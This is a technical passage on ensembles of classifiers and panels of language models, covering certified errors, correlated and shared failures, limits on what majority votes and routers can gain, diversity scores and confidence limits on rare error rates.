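It is uncertain how far this carries over to certified errors. Abe and colleagues and Theisen and colleagues measured predictions without certificates, and Abe and colleagues left out methods that diversify gradients, such as diversity-regularised training. Abe and colleagues also studied averages, while Theisen and colleagues studied majority votes. Weaker members affect a unanimous vote differently, because they often cause it to abstain instead of making an error.

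Suppose two networks each certify a wrong label on 2% of images, and both certify the same wrong label on 1.5% of images. Two weaker networks each certify a wrong label on 4% of images, but they certify the same wrong label on only 0.5%. If every member must certify the answer, the weaker pair makes a third as many certified errors, though it will probably abstain more often. For a user who can tolerate abstentions, diversity might justify a loss of accuracy that would not be worthwhile in an ensemble that averages its members' outputs.

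Training a pair like the second one is difficult because networks that label every training image correctly have no shared training mistakes to penalise. The training procedure would need images the networks still get wrong, such as noisy copies or a separate labelled set, and a penalty when both networks certify the same wrong label. The methods above instead mainly penalise similar scores, similar gradients or small margins on images the networks already classify correctly.

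## Do panels of language models gain from adding members?

A majority vote by a panel of language models is usually more accurate than the panel's average member, but it often does no better than its best member. Adding members helps most when they are about equally accurate and fail on different questions.

Developers often treat agreement among models as a check, for example by having one model review another's answers. Agreement shows only how the models responded to one exact wording. It isn't a certificate, because nobody has proved that they would respond the same way to a slightly different wording. For a panel of language models, the closest equivalent to a certified error is a wrong answer that every member gives.

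### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models on the website Hugging Face and one from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

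On Helm, the average pair agreed on 60% of these questions, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 points more often on Helm and 5 points more often on Hugging Face than two models of average accuracy.

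Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong options would tempt anyone. Accurate models also get fewer questions wrong, and those are probably the more misleading ones.

Shared mistakes distort grading too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key, less accurate models scored too high because any mistake they shared with that model counted as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Across more than 100 models with public weights, it found that more capable models made mistakes more like those of other developers' models.

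### Questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate, here written $\beta$, limits any rule that picks among its members' answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applied this limit to votes and to routers, which are programs that choose which model should answer each question. Neither can be right on more than $1-\beta$ of questions, so the gain over the best member is at most

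$$P(\text{best member wrong})-\beta.$$

Chen measured this for up to 67 models from 21 providers. The tests included competition mathematics (MATH-500), programming problems, and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

| Test | Models | Best model right | Every model wrong | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 11.2 points |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 9.6 points |
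| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 0 of 130 | 15.4 points |

Because the counts are small, Chen also calculates a lower bound on the true co-failure rate. With 17 shared failures in 330 problems, the bound is 3.0% at 97.5% confidence. If the true rate is at least that high, no vote or router could be right on more than 97.0% of such problems. The gain over the best model then can't exceed 13.4 points, assuming that model's true accuracy is 83.6%.

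Chen calls this a certificate, but it applies to the whole panel, not to any single answer. A developer needs questions with known answers to compute it, and can do so before building a router. If the largest possible gain isn't worth the cost of running several models, there is no reason to build the router. On GPQA-Diamond, the panel had no shared failures, so the certificate rules out nothing.

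All 67 models failed on 5.2% of MATH-500 problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen fitted the one-factor model described earlier, with an average hidden correlation of 0.78, and it predicted a rate of 2.1%. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The prediction was accurate for panels of two, but the gap widened as the panel grew.

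Chen's explanation is that every model fails on the same few problems, which pairwise correlations can't show. The 90% interval for the gap is 1.7 to 3.4 times. An earlier version of the analysis estimated it at 32 times because it used the ordinary error correlation, 0.53, instead of the hidden correlation that the statistical model requires.

On the 17 mathematics problems that every model failed, a panel requiring a unanimous vote would abstain whenever the wrong answers differed, so it could give fewer than 17 wrong answers.

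### What limited the gain

On MATH-500, the best model was wrong on 16.4% of problems, and some other model was right on about two-thirds of those. Choosing a correct model whenever there was one would therefore fix most of the best model's errors, although Chen identifies shared failures as the limit on the gain from adding models.

On GPQA-Diamond, the only obstacle was choosing the right model for each question. At least one of the 52 models answered each question correctly, so a perfect router would have scored 100%. Real routers did much worse in Chen's tests, which used 15 models and a mix of easier questions. The best of four routers achieved 9% of the possible gain, which is compatible with no gain. Another router, a language model given a description of each member's strengths, sent every question to the best model. Chen did not train routers for the larger panels.

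The multiple-choice format probably explains why GPQA-Diamond had no shared failures. Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the answer options, and a panel of five language models judged that every tested model failed on 10 of them (12.7%). If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them missed would be about one in 3 million. A question that no model understands would therefore still get some right answers, with nothing to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

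### Two models that accept the same false claim

A common way to seek independent errors is to pair models from different families, meaning different lines of models such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps when two models judge whether claims are true. They define false agreement as both models accepting the same false claim. If the models accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors on those claims have correlation $r$, the false agreement rate is

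$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

This is the earlier formula for two correlated members, extended to unequal error rates.

One study tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. It read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims on which both models wrongly agreed fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

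The formula shows why the benefit was so small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the models in the more varied pair each accept 21.3% of false claims, false agreement is 8.9%, so a slight loss of accuracy cancels almost half the benefit. Halving each model's error rate to 10% would reduce false agreement much further, to 4.2%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

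The probes, for example, had less false agreement than the models' text answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%) when both accepted the same share of claims. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as the text answers' errors.

False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so coming from different families is a poor predictor of how often two models will accept the same false claim.

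### Catching shared errors without an answer key

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The fraction of pairs on which this happens, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, is a lower bound on false agreement.

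Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while false agreement is 10%.

In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true claim, so the floor doesn't count them. The hardest case to detect is when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as if both were right. No method can tell these two cases apart without outside information, since swapping which claim is true would leave every answer unchanged.

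After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreements in text answers, depending on the dataset. With probes, it accounted for 5% to 77%. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore have a low floor and still share many errors. The guarantee fails if a faulty pair contains two true claims.

Gorbett and colleagues looked for the hidden errors by training a detector on the internal activity of both models. It worked fairly well on familiar datasets and much less well on new ones. An ordinary probe trained only to recognise true claims did better on the familiar datasets, so reading the models more accurately again helped more than comparing them.

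### When the best member beats the vote

A panel's vote can be less accurate than its best member if several weaker models make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. On three datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI), the models judged how short texts relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two responses.

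*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The table compares each panel's vote with its best member's answers.

| Test | Models | Best member | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| SNLI | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| RewardBench | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
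| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The judges' errors on MNLI had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges provided 90% of that benefit. Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the vote's score by only 0.2 points, while removing one judge whose errors closely matched those of two others raised it by 1.3 points.

Kohli also found that when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Requiring unanimity still reduced the number of wrong answers on 1,000 items from 282, for the best judge alone, to 29. But it also reduced the number of right answers from 718 to 290, a loss of about 1.7 right answers for each error removed.

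People disagreed about many of the items, so some of those errors may be defensible readings. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

On the Colombian law questions, the vote did much better than the members' average score of 74.6% and beat 11 of the 15 models. It lost to the best model partly because the panel included models that scored below 60%. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

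Manrique and colleagues found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the panel collectively "knows" the answers, because 15 models guessing independently among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. The five questions that every model missed also had problems beyond ordinary difficulty. For example, one depended on a document that the models had not received, and another was ambiguous.

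Unequal members were also a problem in Chen's tests. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier mix.

A panel can outperform every member even when it is worth only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported claims about attributes such as colour. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but its majority vote agreed with the reference labels 95.0% of the time, more often than any single judge did.

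This comparison favours the vote, because experts reviewed only the 11.1% of cases in which it contradicted the dataset's original label. The vote was counted as right in the rest. When an expert checked 400 of these unreviewed cases, the vote was wrong on 12. None of the 12 was among the sample's 100 unanimous cases, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% in unanimous cases.

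### Asking one model several times

Different models aren't always available, so developers often ask one model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Nitarach (2026) tested this method on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems in *Model Capability Dominates*. With eight attempts per problem, an open-weight model from OpenAI solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Giving the attempts different strategies, such as trying small cases or working backwards, made no clear difference. A smaller model with eight attempts averaged 31.0.

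Nitarach argues that varied prompts couldn't help because the attempts were already uncorrelated. But the evidence for this is an artefact of the formula, which gives a correlation of $-1/(N-1)$ whenever some of the $N$ attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, no matter how many are right.

There is better evidence that right answers often lose the vote. According to the competition's organisers, 20 attempts by the larger model included at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, while the best run with voting solved 42. A vote discards a right answer whenever a wrong one is more common, so a reliable way to check candidate answers could recover some of the difference.

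Repeated sampling can also make a checker worse. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked models to check worked solutions to simple equations. For those with unusual steps, GPT-OSS 20B judged the final answer correctly 76.3% of the time when asked once, but the majority vote of seven samples was correct only 32.0% of the time. Two other models had similar drops.

Mazdarani and Toxtli conclude that voting makes consistent mistakes more stable. That probably explains part of the drop, but voting alone can't explain all of it. A majority of seven is wrong only if at least four samples are wrong, so the individual samples must have been right no more than 61% of the time on average. They were already worse than the single answer, perhaps because the researchers used a more random setting to generate them.

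Voting helped a version of Qwen3-14B that had been trained on unusual solutions. With seven samples, it located the first mistake in such solutions, or recognised that there was none, 81.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% with one answer.

### Choosing a panel for diversity

A panel of different models can outperform repeated answers from one model if the models are similarly accurate. In one test by Chen, a panel of three such models scored 2.7 points higher on average than three answers from the best model. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

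Turkmen and colleagues built panels one model at a time, each time adding the model that contributed the most new information about the right answer. These panels did better than equally large panels of the most accurate models on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. However, the method needs questions with known answers to estimate how the models' errors overlap.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, chose panels without using an answer key. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' responses compressed together as files, because responses with similar structure compress better together. They corrected for differences in length and in how often each character appeared.

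On each of ten sets of test questions, pairs of models with less similar responses tended to share fewer wrong answers. The association was modest, and it was clearly distinguishable from chance on only four sets. Tieman and Markou then compared the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible five-model panels with equally capable panels. An answer needed three of the five votes. The table gives averages over the ten sets.

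| Per 100 questions | Diverse panels | Equally capable panels |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing panel members for diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten without losing right ones. This result compares panels of the same size, so it doesn't show whether either kind would beat its best member.

The benefit also depended on the voting rule. When an answer needed four of the five votes, the diverse panels abstained more often than the less diverse ones and were right about as often when they did answer.

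## How can one tell whether another classifier is worth adding?

The most reliable way is to count how many certified errors the extra classifier removes, and how many right answers it loses, on labelled inputs not used in training. The gain should also be larger than one classifier could achieve by abstaining more often. The errors that a few members share can predict how well a large majority vote will do, but most measures of how much members differ are poor guides.

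### Counting errors removed and answers lost

One can run every member once on each held-out image and record its label and whether that label is certified. With a voting rule, these records are enough to score an ensemble of any number of these members. One can then count the correct certified answers, certified errors and abstentions at each size, and plot the errors removed against the correct answers lost.

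The order in which members join affects the plot, because an early member gets the credit for errors that several others would also have removed. Averaging over all possible groups avoids this. Suppose $w$ of $M$ members certify the same wrong label for an image. Under a unanimous vote, a random group of $n$ members makes that certified error with probability

$$\binom{w}{n}\Big/\binom{M}{n}.$$

Adding this up over all images and wrong labels gives the average number of certified errors at size $n$. The same sum for the right labels gives the average number of correct certified answers.

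The value of the last member depends only on images where all members but one certify the same label. Suppose exactly nine of ten members certify the same wrong label on 20 images and the right label on 300. Averaged over which member joins last, the tenth removes 20/10 = 2 errors and loses 300/10 = 30 right answers. Adding it is worthwhile only if an error does more than 15 times as much harm as an abstention. An eleventh member from the same training procedure should, on average, remove no more errors than the tenth.

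### Could one member do as well by abstaining more?

As in the comparison of MASKS with a majority vote, a fair test needs equal numbers of abstentions. One can rank a single member's answers by certified radius, or by the top class's lead over the runner-up, and withhold the lowest-ranked ones until that member abstains as often as the ensemble. This matching doesn't require labels.

On MNIST, the 608 networks of Hoseinpour Dehkordi and colleagues abstained on 478 images and made 3 errors, while one network with the noise check abstained on 373 and made 71. To abstain as often as the ensemble, the single network would have to withhold 105 more answers. Choosing them at random would remove fewer than one error on average. The network would match the ensemble's 3 errors only if 68 of the 105 were errors, which would require a very good ranking of its answers by how likely they are to be wrong.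 The published counts don't include a comparison at equal abstention.

### No errors in 15,850 answers

Certified errors can be so rare that a test finds none, which doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. The exact method for calculating a limit, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, finds the highest error rate at which seeing so few errors would still have a 5% chance. With no errors in $N$ answers, this upper limit at 95% confidence is

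$$1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

On Fruit-360, 74 networks gave 15,850 verified answers without an error, so the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.019%, or one in 5,300. The 3 in the approximation becomes 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. On MNIST, 3 errors in 9,522 answers give an observed rate of 0.03% and an upper limit of 0.08%. Showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers without an error.

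These limits assume that the test images are drawn independently from the same source as future images. The Fruit-360 photographs are frames from short films of rotating fruit, so many are nearly identical and the 0.019% figure understates the uncertainty.

Choosing the ensemble size on the same images also makes the limit too low, because the size with the fewest errors may have come out best by chance. The simplest solution is to choose the size on one set of images and report the result on another. Alternatively, one can fix a shortlist in advance and divide the allowed 5% chance of a mistake among the candidates, as Pollanen (2026) describes in *The Price of Correlated Tests*. With all 74 ensemble sizes on Fruit-360 as candidates, each would get 5%/74, and the limit would rise from 0.019% to 0.046%.

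### Predicting a large vote from three members

Training more members can be expensive, so it helps to have a forecast first. Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, predict the error of a majority vote of $N$ networks from only three. Let $e$ be the three networks' average error rate and $d$ the share of inputs on which two of them disagree, averaged over the three pairs. Let $s$ be the share on which two are both wrong but give different labels. In this notation, their estimate is

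$$E_N\approx\frac{4}{3}\left[e-\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{d-s}{2}\right].$$

Here $d-s$ is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the pair is wrong. As $N$ grows, the bracketed term approaches the share on which both are wrong, so the error rate of a very large vote should be about four-thirds of that share.

Suppose each network is wrong on 10% of inputs, two networks disagree on 9%, and two give different wrong answers on 1%. Two networks are then both wrong on 6%. The predicted error is 9.8% for three networks, 8.5% for ten and 8.0% for a very large number, so there is little reason to train more than ten.

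The factor of four-thirds comes from a conjecture by Kim and colleagues. For each input, let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong. The bracket equals the average of $W^2$, and a majority vote can fail only where $W$ is at least one half. The conjecture is that the fraction of inputs with $W$ above one half is less than four-thirds of the average of $W^2$. Kim and colleagues expect this to hold for independently trained networks that label all their training examples correctly, and it held for all but one such ensemble they tested.

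In tests on five image collections, using 8 to 20 networks, the estimated curve was very close to the curve from real votes. The estimate can still be too pessimistic. In the one-factor model with 10% error and a hidden correlation of 0.5, it gives a limit of 4.3%, while the exact figure is 3.5%. With fully independent errors, it gives 1.3%, although the true limit is zero.

The estimate also requires all members to come from one training procedure, and it covers ordinary majority votes without abstentions. Certified errors under a unanimous vote have a simpler bound, because an ensemble can't make more of them than any two of its members make when they vote as a pair.

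### Comparing disagreement with error

Theisen and colleagues proved a guarantee to go with their upper limit on what voting can achieve. If $R$ is the disagreement rate divided by the average error rate and there are $K$ classes, a majority vote removes at least

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}R-\frac{3K-4}{K}$$

of the average member's errors. With two classes this is $R-1$, so members that err on 10% of inputs and disagree on 15% are sure to lose at least half their errors by voting. With ten classes, the guarantee starts only when $R$ is above 1.44. The example with 10% error and 9% disagreement has a ratio of 0.9, so it gets no guarantee of improvement.

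The guarantee needs a condition called competence. For every $t$ up to one half, inputs on which between $t$ and half of the members are wrong must be at least as common as inputs on which between half and $1-t$ are wrong. The earlier made-up population that errs 80% of the time on 1.25% of inputs violates this condition, and a large vote was worse than one member in that case. When the condition holds, voting can't do worse than the average member, though it can still do worse than the best one.

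### Diversity scores and members' ability

A high diversity score may only mean that some members are weak. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, checked five such scores on language models, using tests of general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and combining facts from several documents (MuSiQue). Kim evaluated every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models, counting a vote as right if at least two members were right.

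The table shows how often the vote beat the best member and how two of the scores correlated with the vote's gain over that member. Shared errors are questions that both members of a pair got wrong.

| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Disagreement, no adjustment | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| Disagreement, best and average accuracy held fixed | +0.29 | +0.25 | −0.13 |
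| Shared errors, best and average accuracy held fixed | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Shared errors, all three accuracies held fixed | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Disagreement appears to help on two of the tests when accuracy is held fixed. Without that adjustment, it appears to hurt, because groups that disagree more tend to contain weaker models. Another score, the share of questions on which at least one of a pair is wrong, correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error, so it measured little beyond that error.

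Shared errors look more useful, but part of their link with the gain is arithmetic. If $B$ is the best member's accuracy, $D$ the average share of questions on which two members are both wrong, and $F$ the share on which all three are, then the gain is exactly

$$1-B-3D+2F.$$

The labels needed to calculate $D$ are also enough to calculate the gain itself. In an exploratory test on held-out questions, none of the five scores improved predictions much once all three members' accuracies were known.

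In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. But the other two members outvoted the best member's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones. Kim also used half the questions to choose each group's best member and the rest to compare that member with the vote. The vote then beat the chosen member in 16.2%, 12.8% and 3.4% of groups, partly because the chosen member was not always the best on the new questions.

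### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

The error correlation $r$ is smaller than the one-factor model's hidden, or latent, correlation $\rho$. An estimate of $\rho$ from errors coded as 0 or 1 is called a tetrachoric correlation. Pollanen gives $r=(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$ for a 50% error rate. The gap between $r$ and $\rho$ grows as errors become rarer, as the table shows for $\rho=0.5$.

| Each member's error rate | Error correlation $r$ | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
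|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 33% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.25 | 3.2% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.13% | 0.01% |

In the last row, the members fail together 13 times as often as independent members would, even though their error correlation is only 0.12. With 0.12 in place of 0.5, the one-factor model predicts that a majority vote of very many members errs on about one in 100 billion inputs, when the correct limit is 0.05%. The opposite mistake is to use 0.5 as the error correlation, which gives joint errors on 0.5% of inputs, about four times the correct rate.

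Chen found the same problem in tests on programming tasks. The error correlation made shared failures look 17 times as common as the model predicted, while the latent correlation made them look 3.1 times as common.

Confusing the latent correlation between tests with the correlation between their 0/1 results could make a developer overestimate the share of released models that are good. In Pollanen's example, a developer has 500 candidate models, only 10 of them good, and releases those that pass all 12 tests. Each test passes a bad model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. With a latent correlation of 0.2, 93.7% of released models would be good, but with 0.4 only 61.6% would be. A latent correlation of 0.4 produces 0/1 correlations of only about 0.25 among bad models and 0.15 among good ones, so a developer who confused the two could easily enter 0.2 instead of 0.4.

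A low error correlation can also hide similarity between members of unequal ability. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) notes that two models can agree perfectly on which items are hard and still have a very low ordinary correlation. If one member fails on the hardest 1% of inputs and another on the hardest 20%, their error correlation is only 0.20, even though the second fails on every input where the first does. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) explains that this correlation measures how close two events are to being the same event, not how strongly they depend on each other.

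The latent correlation is hard to estimate when errors are very rare. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that estimates become unstable when a model votes almost the same way every time. When there are only a few certified errors, counting joint errors directly and giving their confidence limit is better.

### Signs that more members will not help

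One sign that another classifier is not worth adding is that the number of certified errors stays the same as members are added. An eleventh member of the same kind will probably leave all 12 certified errors in place if six members and ten members make the same 12, and there are no other images on which nine of the ten certify the same wrong label.

It also helps to check whether members that fail on the same input choose the same wrong label. With ten classes, two members that picked wrong labels at random would match one time in nine. When the wrong labels vary, a vote that requires unanimity abstains, and even a few correct votes may win a plurality. If the wrong labels nearly always match, the failing members act like a single voter, and adding more of them only increases the apparent support for the mistake.

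A classifier trained on different data or by another method may still help. The quickest first test is to run it on the surviving errors. If it certifies the same wrong labels, adding it can't remove those errors under a unanimous vote. If it gives different answers, the gain still needs to be confirmed on fresh images, because almost any new classifier will look good on a set made up of the old ones' mistakes.
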